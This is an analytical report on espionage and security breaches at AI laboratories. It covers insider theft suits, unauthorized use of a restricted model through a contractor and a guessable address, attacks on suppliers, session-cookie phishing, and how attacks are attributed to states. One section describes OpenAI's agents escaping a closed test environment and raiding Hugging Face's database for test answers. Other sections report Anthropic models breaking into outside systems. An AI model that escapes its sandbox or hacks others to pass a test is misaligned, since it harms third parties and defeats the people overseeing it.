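xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in August 2025. According to its complaint, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July and resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. xAI said it discovered the copying on 11 August while reviewing logs from its security software, and that Li then admitted it in writing. Neither this suit nor xAI's other best-known suit over departing staff involves a foreign state.

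In early September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Courts make such orders to prevent harm while a case continues, after a brief review of the evidence and without deciding liability. For a company in xAI's position, the order may be worth more than damages years later, because the company most fears the engineer's first few months at a competitor.

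Later that month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. The complaint named Li and two other former employees, an engineer whom xAI accused of copying source code and a finance executive. OpenAI denied the claims. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had said too little about any wrongdoing by OpenAI. Hiring someone who took files from a previous employer is not enough to make a company liable. xAI would have to show that OpenAI encouraged the theft, or that it obtained or used the secrets when it knew or should have known that they were stolen.

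Prosecutors had much the same difficulty with Ding. Logs can prove that an employee copied a file, but they rarely show for whom, and a competitor or government that benefits from the theft has good reason to put nothing in writing.

### Other cases

In February 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three engineers in California over secrets from Google and other technology companies, mostly about processors for mobile devices. Prosecutors allege that the three sent some of the material to Iran, but the charges are trade secret theft and obstruction of justice, not economic espionage. Prosecutors say that after Google's security systems detected one of the engineers moving files, she photographed the screen of her husband's work computer, which belonged to a different employer. Photographing a screen would work equally well against an AI laboratory, because software that monitors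 file transfers does not detect it.

Prosecutors can charge an insider as a foreign agent when they have evidence that the insider worked for a foreign government, as they did in an older case outside AI. In 2019 they charged two former Twitter employees and a third man with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. The employees had allegedly looked up private information about Twitter users and passed it to Saudi officials. Alfozan's charge contains no comparable allegation. The Twitter case is a reason to take the possibility of Saudi recruitment seriously, but it is not evidence about him.

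### How long the insiders went unnoticed

| Accused | Time from first known act to discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding (convicted of trade secret theft, appealing) | About 19 months | An alert about a late upload, news of his conference appearance, then a search of old logs |
| Alfozan (not guilty plea, awaiting trial) | Two days for the first device; several weeks at most for the recordings | A routine check of the room, then a camera |
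| Li (civil suit) | 17 days | A review of security logs |

The most worrying figure is the 19 months Google took to find Ding's uploads, especially because its records contained them all along. Google looked only after Ding publicly presented himself as the head of another company, and it then found the uploads quickly. A more discreet thief might have left with the files undetected.

According to xAI, its technical monitoring detected that Li had taken the files, but only after Li had resigned and held them for more than two weeks. That is fast enough to stop a new employer from building a product on the files if a court acts quickly. It would be too slow against somebody who meant to sell the files or board a plane, because a buyer could copy them within minutes.

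At OpenAI, the decisive step was a physical search, in which someone looked behind a television and found a recorder. Network monitoring might never have revealed the device, because it stored sound on its own memory card, and the questions put to the workplace tool would probably have looked harmless one at a time. A search of a conference room, by contrast, could not have found Ding's uploads.

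Three cases are too few to give a reliable average for how long insiders go unnoticed. They also include only thefts that were discovered, which leaves out the longest ones, including any still going on.

### What never reaches a court

Court records leave out undiscovered thefts. The thefts they miss most often are probably of algorithmic insights that a departing engineer carries in her head. Even if her old employer suspected her, a court would find it hard to separate the secret from her general skill, which she is free to take to her next job.

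Prosecutors can charge a suspect who is abroad, but a trial normally has to wait until he returns or another country hands him over. In the Twitter case, one of the former employees had left for Saudi Arabia years before prosecutors charged him. A state that plants an employee can plan to call him home at the first sign of suspicion. If such people tend to escape, most insiders who are tried will be amateurs and opportunists, and a reader of court records will underestimate the professionals.

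Companies can also keep a case out of court. An employer that finds copied files may ask the engineer to return them, sign a promise of secrecy and leave, without telling anyone else. This is sometimes reasonable, for example when somebody kept old work out of carelessness. It also avoids the risk of revealing more secrets in a lawsuit, where the other side's lawyers and experts may need to see what was taken, even under a protective order. In Alfozan's case, the defence wants to review evidence with Claude, which is made by one of OpenAI's main competitors, and prosecutors are contesting the plan.

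The lack of an espionage charge is only weak evidence that no state was involved. Prosecutors usually prefer charges they can prove, and it is much easier to prove that a man hid a recorder than to prove whom he hid it for. They may also hold intelligence that they do not want to show a defendant. But this reasoning would fit any defendant, including one who acted alone, so it is not evidence that a state was involved.

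## Break-ins that companies have reported

Outsiders who break into an AI company rarely end up in court, because the police must first identify and catch them. The public usually learns of a break-in from the company itself, or from journalists whose story the company at least partly confirms. The company knows more than almost anyone else about what the intruder accessed, and it decides how much of that to publish.

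### OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023, someone broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's products and technology. The New York Times first reported the break-in in 2024, and ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* summarises its report. The intruder took details of how OpenAI designs its AI systems but apparently did not reach training data, algorithms, research results or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, who learned of the break-in more than a year later. OpenAI had not confirmed the story when ITPro published its article, so the public account relies on the newspaper's sources.

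The claim that no algorithms were stolen from the staff forum is plausible if "algorithms" means the code that trains and runs the models, because that code was probably stored elsewhere. But the know-how that researchers share in conversation is algorithmic insight too, and a staff forum is one of the first places a thief would look for it. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure that a thief who took design details from the forum took no algorithms.

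OpenAI reportedly kept quiet about the break-in because the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a government. By the first reason, a laboratory could also keep quiet about the theft of its best training method, since that is not customer or partner data. The second reason did not satisfy some OpenAI employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there at the time, argued that a state such as China could have hacked the same messaging system just as easily.

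His point holds even if OpenAI was right about the intruder. A lone individual would normally belong in one of RAND's two lowest attacker classes, and a foreign intelligence service could use any route that he could. However, the break-in is weak evidence about the security of the weights. A company can run an easily hacked forum and still guard its models well, because hundreds of people need to read the forum but very few need to copy the weights.

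### The restricted Mythos model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. It gave access only to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a similar model.

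Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly, without authorization, since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents its reporters saw. Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

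The group needed no advanced hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reports that one member had access through a job at an outside contractor of Anthropic. The group then guessed the model's online address, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* criticises Anthropic for relying on its suppliers' environments instead of technical controls to keep people out. That criticism seems fair, because a guessable address does little harm if the server checks whether each account has permission to use that model.

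The group could query Mythos, but nothing published suggests that it obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. Its members belonged to a Discord channel for people who hunt for information about unreleased models as a hobby, according to the Bloomberg extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The group seems to have done little with its access. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that it used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

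Anthropic told CBS News that it had detected no breach beyond the supplier's environment and no compromise of its own systems. Tech Brew (2026) reports that a member of the Discord server claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Nobody has publicly verified that claim, but it does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement, because the group may have reached several models through that environment alone.

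It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before the press did. Its spokesperson said the company was looking into "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests, but does not prove, that it learned of the problem from outside. The group would have been hard to spot, because a contractor who evaluates models sends them all sorts of questions, and a request for a simple website looks like routine testing.

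The group's budget and apparent purpose put it in OC1, RAND's class for amateurs. But a single contractor gave the group some of an insider's access free of charge, and RAND puts insiders in OC3. A laboratory that ranked its likely attackers by budget alone would have underestimated this group.

### Break-ins at suppliers

Mercor, the source of the leaked information about Anthropic's practices, recruits large numbers of experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), hackers stole private data from Mercor and auctioned it. The stolen material included the data that Mercor sells and internal records that could help someone impersonate its experts. Mercor also holds sensitive personal and biometric data, which it uses to verify its experts' identities.

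A person familiar with the matter said that Mercor had paid the ransom the hackers demanded. Paying may persuade thieves not to publish or sell what they took, but the victim cannot confirm that they deleted every copy. CAIS notes that it remained unclear what the hackers would do.

CAIS suggests that the stolen data may be worth billions and mentions that investors had recently valued Mercor at $10 billion. That valuation is a poor guide to the loss because it covers the whole business, including the customers, recruiters and future sales that Mercor kept. A better measure of the data's value to a competitor would be the cost of hiring experts to write equivalent examples, reduced to the extent that the stolen data doesn't meet the competitor's needs. CAIS doesn't provide an estimate of this kind with its figure.

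The break-in harmed the laboratories in two ways. Competitors may have obtained training examples that OpenAI or Anthropic had paid for, and a group of hobbyists learned enough about Anthropic's habits to guess the address of a restricted model. Neither required access to a laboratory's own network, so a laboratory could have truthfully told the public that its systems were secure while hackers who had broken into its supplier were auctioning its training data.

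The attack on Mercor was one of a series of attacks on software and services that the AI industry relies on. In some of them, hackers also installed backdoors on developers' computers, which are hidden ways to get back in. Google's threat intelligence group linked one of the largest attacks to North Korea, according to CAIS, but that does not mean North Korean hackers attacked Mercor.

Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an outside AI got into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through another company's business software, though Anthropic said the AI had not reached weights, source code or users' messages.

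### Applicants with false identities

An intruder can also get inside a company by being hired. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks before it sells shares to the public. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in the filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue.

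CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the same danger as a possibility: bad actors could try to get a job at Anthropic under a false identity to reach its proprietary information. In the sentence that Constantin quotes, Anthropic reports past attempts, but it does not say that anyone succeeded or give a number, date, country or motive.

Companies about to sell shares list almost every risk their lawyers can think of, partly because investors may sue over one that they left out. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. This is a good reason to discount a prospectus's warnings about what might happen, but a weaker reason to doubt its statements about past events, since a company that invents them can get into serious legal trouble.

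Even a real attempt to get hired under a false identity is not necessarily espionage. Someone may give a false name because he lives in a country under sanctions and wants an American salary, because he already has another full-time job, or because his real employment record would put an employer off. A recruiter who discovers that the passport or the face on the video call was false may never learn the applicant's motive. If he is hired, someone who wanted only the money may still end up spying later, because he has an employee's access and anyone who discovers his secret can threaten to reveal it.

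The theft at Mercor makes this problem somewhat worse. An impostor with a real expert's records can pose as that expert and pass a background check, without having to invent publications and former colleagues. There is no public evidence that anyone has used Mercor's data in this way.

Anthropic's statement is the most direct public evidence of hiring fraud aimed at a leading AI laboratory, but it documents attempts, not thefts. The three insider cases with the best public evidence, at Google, OpenAI and xAI, did not involve false identities. RAND's experts considered planted candidates mainly a danger from states. Candidates planted by states would also be the most likely to escape notice, so the public record cannot show whether the experts were right.

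Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that outsiders could pressure its existing employees into sharing sensitive data. A hiring check would find nothing wrong with such an employee, who has a real name and a clean record.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. A month's delay can put a company behind its competitors, so it is better evidence of real concern than written warnings. The delay also implies that Anthropic considered its earlier protection too weak for the new model, though not that anyone had stolen an old one.

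### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a large online library from which laboratories and many other organisations download AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder, apparently an autonomous AI agent, had broken into its systems. It did not know who was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried it out.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using a freely available set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. It had removed the safeguards that normally limit such behaviour. The agents were supposed to work in a closed environment, but they reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions and took some from the production database that runs its live service. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that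 the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most powerful public model, and a stronger unreleased one.

Hugging Face had found and contained the attack by the time OpenAI contacted it. Its staff had first tried to use a model from a leading American laboratory for the defence, but the model's safeguards hindered them. Such safeguards cannot easily distinguish a defender analysing an attack from an attacker seeking help with one. The staff switched to a freely downloadable model from Z.ai, a Chinese company. After the incident OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work.

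Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The suspicion was correct, but he offered no other public evidence for it, and a spy agency could be sophisticated too. Hugging Face could probably not have confirmed the suspicion from its own records. OpenAI confirmed it by checking its records and admitting responsibility, which a criminal group or a foreign state would be most unlikely to do.

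According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggested that its models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test, which is less alarming than a wish to do damage would be. This is the company's own interpretation of what its models wrote and did, and a model's written explanation may not match what drove its behaviour.

Kahn and Forlini report that OpenAI had disclosed earlier the same week that the unreleased model had also escaped from closed environments in other tests. It had not entered another company's systems in those cases, and OpenAI did not say when they had happened. Both companies were still investigating when OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. OpenAI said it was tightening the controls in its research environment, even if this slowed its research.

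The case is unusually well documented, however the courts treat an attack that no person ordered. The victim published an account within days, and the attacker's owner then confirmed its role and gave its own account. But the case is a poor model for espionage, because a spy would have tried to avoid attention and would have had no reason to look for the answers to a test.

### What "no indication" is worth

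After a break-in, a company often says that it has found no indication of access to model weights. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether investigators searched complete records and found nothing or had only poor records to search.

The records are mostly logs, which software writes automatically whenever somebody signs in, opens a file or sends data out of the network. The more likely the logs were to show a theft, the more reassuring it is to find no trace of one. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that an intruder copied the weights, and then find no trace. If the logs would have revealed nine thefts out of ten, the chance falls to about 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1, divided by 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9). If they would have revealed only three out of ten, it falls only to about 7 per cent. These figures are invented, and companies that report finding no trace of a theft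 rarely publish enough for outsiders to estimate the real ones.

A company's logs do not always show a theft. They may not cover a supplier's servers or a forgotten copy of a model made for a test. The company may delete old entries to save money before anyone suspects a theft. An intruder with enough control of a system may also be able to change its logs, unless the company immediately sends them to a separate machine that the intruder cannot reach.

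Finding a break-in depends on someone looking for it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that this review missed a set of sessions. Anthropic found them in August, and they led it to a fourth incident, which dated from January. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that a wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. All four incidents came from tests that the same outside partner had built.

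In these cases Anthropic's models attacked others, and nobody stole anything from Anthropic. They are still a useful check on how well a laboratory searches its records, because Anthropic had every reason to search carefully. In its first announcement, the company could honestly have said that it knew of three incidents, but it would have been wrong about the total. It deserves some credit for continuing to search after that announcement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents, along with one in a British government test, partly to "a failure of operational security". The company also engaged METR, an independent research organisation, to investigate, according to The Straits Times.

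Disclosure took very different lengths of time in the cases where the public record allows a comparison.

| Incident | Time until the public heard | Who told the public | Who else examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum, early 2023 | More than a year | The New York Times | No published outside investigation |
| Use of Mythos without permission, April 2026 | Less than three weeks | Bloomberg | Bloomberg's reporters saw documents |
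| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Within the same week | Hugging Face | OpenAI, which was running the agents |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 in outside systems, January 2026 | About eight months | Anthropic | METR, initially for eight weeks |

The victim that announced its break-in fastest did not yet know who had attacked it. Both incidents in which an outsider accessed something belonging to a leading laboratory became public through the press. This may be chance, since there are so few cases, but a laboratory has less reason to disclose a break-in when only its own secrets are involved and no customer needs a warning. Early in September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, which OpenAI had not disclosed until then. If companies stay silent even when outsiders have been harmed, they presumably do so more often when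 they are the only victims.

As written, Anthropic's agreement with METR provides the strongest outside check in the table. METR was to have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees had permission to give it confidential information. That much access would let a reviewer examine whether the company searched the right records, which a journalist with a few documents cannot do.

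A statement about weights also does not cover other kinds of information. For example, the assurance OpenAI gave after the recorder was found in its conference room may have been entirely accurate, but it did not cover what people had said there.

A search that finds no sign of theft is stronger evidence that a company's weights are safe than that its methods are. The file of weights is so large that reasonably complete logs should record someone sending it out. But a thief who uses a researcher's account to open a page of notes may leave the same log entry as the researcher would.

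## Evidence that states are behind attacks

Before investigators can blame a state, they have to work out whether several attacks came from one group, which country the group serves, which organisation employs its members and who gave the order. Most public attributions stop well before identifying who gave the order.

### How investigators identify a group

Investigators usually start with what the attackers left behind. If this includes malicious software, they compare its code with earlier samples. A program that only one group has used is strong evidence against that group, but hackers share, sell and copy a lot of their software. The source code of Gh0st RAT, a program for controlling someone else's computer, has been public since 2008, and many groups have built their own versions. Attackers can also make their code resemble another group's. The software that disrupted the 2018 Winter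 Olympics in South Korea imitated North Korean programs, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

The next clue is the internet infrastructure, meaning the web addresses and servers behind the attack. Setting these up is tedious, so groups fall into habits, such as buying addresses from the same seller and giving them similar names. An investigator who has one phishing address can search registration records for others that fit the pattern, and so connect attacks on different victims. Infrastructure is weaker evidence of the attackers' nationality, because anybody can rent a server abroad or break into one. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a group they linked to Russia, had taken over the tools and servers of Iranian hackers, so a victim who traced a Turla attack to one of those servers would have blamed Iran.

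A group's targets suggest who would want the information. A group that pursues Taiwanese diplomats, exiled Uyghurs and American chip designers probably serves China, since few others would want all three. A single target is much less informative, because every major state and some companies would like to read an American AI researcher's email.

Working habits include the hours and holidays attackers keep, their computers' language settings and how they open a conversation. Activity from nine to six, Beijing time, suggests office workers in China, but Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia share that time zone. Attackers who know that investigators check their hours of activity can also work at night.

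Finally, investigators compare their findings with those of partners. Another security company may have seen the same servers used against a different victim, and an email provider can look up how the sender of the phishing message opened the account. Technical traces almost never reveal who ordered an attack, but an intelligence agency may have intercepted the attackers' conversations, which could.

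The combined strength of several clues depends on whether they are independent. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20 per cent chance that a certain group is responsible, then finds three clues, each four times as likely to appear if the group is responsible as if it is not. If the clues are independent, the chance rises to about 94 per cent (odds of 1 to 4, multiplied by 4 three times, become 16 to 1). If all three come from one server that someone else could have hijacked, they count as one clue and the chance is only 50 per cent. Similarly, a company's conclusion is no more likely to be correct because five other companies repeat it.

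In 2025, the American email security company Proofpoint attributed a series of attacks with "high confidence" to a group it calls TA415. It based the attribution on several independent overlaps with the group's known infrastructure, and on the group's methods and usual targets.

### Who employs the group

Even a correct attribution to a country leaves several possible relationships with its government.

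| Who carries out the attack | Relationship with the state | Evidence that could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| A state body, such as an intelligence service | Part of the state | Intercepted orders, or the identification of individual officers |
| A contractor | The state pays for the attack or buys the results | Contracts, invoices or leaked messages |
| Tolerated criminals | The state leaves them alone, perhaps in return for favours | Proof of the favours; police inaction alone is ambiguous |
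| A company acting for itself | None is necessary | Proof of who ordered the theft and who used the material |

An attack is not state-sponsored merely because a government tolerates it. Companies acting for themselves are also easy to confuse with their governments. CoinGeek's *Chinese hackers top threat to AI, IP tech firms* reports that in April 2026 the White House blamed the distillation of American models on "foreign entities, principally based in China", a phrase that does not name the Chinese state.

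Contractors are particularly important in China. According to SecurityWeek, TA415 operates in Chengdu as a private government contractor called Chengdu 404 Network Technology. Proofpoint says that group members indicted by the United States reportedly claimed links to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian foreign intelligence service. These claims would be weak evidence on their own, because criminals have reasons to boast of powerful connections.

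There is better evidence about i-Soon, another contractor that has done business with Chengdu 404, because somebody leaked i-Soon's internal documents in 2024. The next year, American prosecutors charged eight of its employees. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon billed Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it sometimes hacked on its own initiative and looked for a buyer afterwards. In those cases the state would not have chosen the target, although i-Soon was hacking in order to sell to its agencies.

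*Tall Tales* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes a phishing group with links to China that seems only to get into email accounts. Citizen Lab thinks this may indicate a specific state contract, with other groups handling surveillance and harassment. If the work is divided this way, the people who steal a password may not know what their client wants it for. International law has its own tests for whether the client's government is then legally responsible.

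### TA419 and the AI policy experts

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), which the press covered on 1 October 2026, describes a group that the company calls TA419. Since at least April 2025 the group has been phishing people at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms, mostly in the United States and Japan, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*.

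The group's recent campaign targeted American experts on AI policy. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that from 8 July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House's science and technology office, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. In February it had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, which people in Washington were debating at the time.

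The first emails invited experts to join an invented advisory committee or contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls. Only those who replied received the harmful link, which led to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, with a fake login window. The page passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real servers, so the login worked as usual, including the one-time code. The attackers could then capture the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in, and use the account themselves. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which work only on the genuine site.

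Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations in the July campaign, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Proofpoint did not name the targets, but Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler said the email "felt slightly, nebulously off", and he found out it was fake by asking others in the field. There is no public evidence that the group got into any of the targets' accounts.

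Proofpoint linked the group to China based on its malicious software, infrastructure and choice of targets. Stan (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that some later messages carried infected files, which may be where the software came from. The press accounts do not identify the software, so readers cannot judge how distinctive it was. The phishing page was a customised version of a free tool that anyone can download.

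The infrastructure is better evidence that one group was behind the attacks than that the group was Chinese. According to Help Net Security, TA419 usually buys its web addresses from NameSilo, names them after file-sharing services and hides its servers behind Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Many criminals also set up their infrastructure this way.

The targets are more revealing. The group pursued American defence and foreign policy experts, and registered addresses that imitated the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank in Washington), the website of Japan's defence minister and the body that handles Japan's unofficial relations with Taiwan. Russia or North Korea might want to read the Japanese defence minister's correspondence, but the whole list fits China best.

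The choice of targets shows whose interests the attacks serve, but it is weak evidence of who employs the attackers. Proofpoint's label, "China-aligned", is suitably cautious because it would also fit a contractor. Headlines about "Chinese spies" went further than Proofpoint's label.

Proofpoint thought the targeting suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". The people approached worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. An export control expert may have a draft rule or know which officials oppose it, but has no model weights to steal. The draft or the names would help a government preparing for negotiations or a company trying to buy chips before the rules change. The group had long been interested in defence, energy and foreign policy, which supports this reading. Mark Kelly, Proofpoint's analyst, called the AI experts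 "an extension of that remit rather than a departure from it".

The word "alone" allows for theft as well. Policy experts correspond with laboratory staff, so an attacker who took over an expert's account could use it to send staff messages much more convincing than a stranger's. But no one has reported that TA419 tried this, and its use of an Anthropic employee's name is not evidence of an attack on Anthropic.

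In a similar case the year before, suspected Chinese hackers posed as John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, in emails to people involved in trade policy. The recipients included government agencies, law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025).

### Phishing aimed at laboratory staff

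The best-documented attempt on a laboratory's own staff dates from 2024. That May, Proofpoint reported that a Chinese-speaking group had sent phishing emails to fewer than ten people, all connected to one leading American AI organisation, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). Opening the attachment would have installed SugarGh0st, a descendant of Gh0st RAT. Proofpoint called the group UNK_SweetSpecter, using the prefix "UNK" because it had not yet linked the activity to an established group.

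In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected was based in China, had targeted its employees. The attackers emailed staff while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help with error messages. OpenAI said its security systems stopped the emails before they reached work inboxes. The group also wrote to employees' personal addresses, which a company's filters do not cover.

The same group also had ChatGPT accounts, so OpenAI could see activity that victims of phishing normally cannot. The group had used the accounts to research software vulnerabilities and get help with scripts, among other things. OpenAI therefore had evidence both as the group's target and as its supplier, and Proofpoint had further evidence from its email business. Together, this was unusually good corroboration that one group was at work. The evidence that a state was involved was weaker. The operators'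 language and their use of a program derived from one that anyone can download are also consistent with Chinese criminals or a Chinese company, and in May Proofpoint had said that it could not tie the campaign to a particular state's objective with high confidence.

### CrowdStrike's figures for technology companies

Security companies also publish totals, which cover many more attacks in much less detail. For the year to the end of March 2026, CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software and investigates break-ins, attributed more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to groups linked to China.

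The published figures do not establish CrowdStrike's interpretation that China was stealing AI capabilities it could not build fast enough itself. TechInformed explains that they cover hardware makers, IT consultants, chip companies and software firms. AI laboratories are a tiny part of that sector. CrowdStrike named no victims, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers pose biggest espionage threat to tech firms, CrowdStrike says*. The number of intrusions also does not show what the intruders took. A break-in at a consulting firm to reach one of its customers would add as much to the total as the theft of a training method.

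CrowdStrike also attributed 47 per cent of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions in the sector to a single North Korean group. In an interactive intrusion, a person works inside the victim's network by hand instead of leaving everything to software. The two shares add up to 105 per cent, so they must be percentages of different totals, and they do not show whether China or North Korea was more active overall. Financially motivated attacks made up 65 per cent of all interactive operations, so criminals were more active than either country.

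According to the same release, a Chinese group that CrowdStrike calls MURKY PANDA affected more than 340 organisations by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* reports that these organisations came from various sectors, so they were not all technology companies, let alone AI laboratories.

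CrowdStrike's finding is reasonable evidence that Chinese groups are very active against the sector that includes AI laboratories, but much weaker evidence of how often they attack the laboratories themselves or how often they succeed.

### North Korea, Russia and Iran

The North Korean group in CrowdStrike's figures gets into companies by being hired. Its members win remote IT jobs using American front companies and false identities improved with AI. AsiaOne reports that most of their pay goes to the North Korean government and that their access can also be used for spying. The false applicants that Anthropic mentioned in its prospectus would fit this scheme, but no public evidence connects them to it.

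North Korean groups also tamper with free software that many programmers use. CrowdStrike blamed one of them for an attack on Axios, a software component that programmers download about 100 million times a week. In August 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) reported that groups linked to North Korea had planted harmful code in 131 packages for building AI systems. Such an attack could reach a laboratory that nobody in Pyongyang had chosen as a target, so finding the code on a laboratory's machines would not prove that North Korea wanted its models.

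AsiaOne reports that Russian and Iranian groups spy heavily on technology companies and sometimes destroy data. There is little public evidence that Russia or Iran has attacked a leading AI laboratory. Constantin mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, but that charge alone does not implicate a state.

A friendly email from a false expert is weak evidence of TA419's nationality, because both Iranian and North Korean hackers use similar disguises. Paul Hastings, a law firm, reports that an Iranian group called Charming Kitten poses as journalists and scholars, sometimes inventing several people for one conversation. It also reports that North Korea's Kimsuky approaches think tanks while posing as a reporter looking for comment.

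### The reports about Nvidia's former chief executive

Intelligence services also approach people in person, which leaves even less technical evidence. The most prominent recent allegation concerns Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that laboratories use for training. In November 2026 The New York Times reported on a memo that American officials had received that spring. According to the memo, China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, to gather information on American AI chips and on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Officials thought she might also have been meant to influence Nvidia's position on selling chips to China.

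The News International's *How one executive's alleged exposure to foreign intelligence tests America's AI chip* reports that the officials did not think Jensen Huang knew of any spying. Nvidia said that his dealings with the woman alleged to be a spy were ordinary business with a customer and that no confidential information was shared. China denied that she was a spy. Nvidia's board opened an investigation and said it had no reason to believe that the company's secrets or national security had been compromised. Huang resigned four days later, on 12 November. Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* says the company gave no specific reason. He had admitted to staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife, but did not say with whom.

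Nobody has proved the central claim that she worked for Chinese intelligence. The US attorney general said on the day of the resignation that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. CNN reported that officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence, and Reuters could not verify the espionage allegations, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*. Reuters did verify photographs of the two together at several events, but these show only that they knew each other, which nobody disputes. The resignation is also poor evidence of espionage, since an affair and a board investigation can lead to a resignation without any spying.

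### China's denials and its own accusations

China denies all of this. After CrowdStrike's June report, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China "opposes hacking activities" and fights them in accordance with the law, and it rejected what it called smears in the name of cybersecurity. The denial did not address particular attacks, though CrowdStrike had named no victims.

China also accuses the United States of hacking, and it uses much the same methods of attribution. In 2022 its national computer virus centre and the security company Qihoo 360 blamed America's National Security Agency (NSA) for attacks on Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. They said that 98 per cent of the activity fell within American office hours and that it stopped on American public holidays. They also identified 41 hacking tools, 16 of which matched NSA tools that an unknown group had leaked years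 earlier. Anyone could have used those tools after the leak, so the match is open to the same objection as the SugarGh0st evidence. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time.

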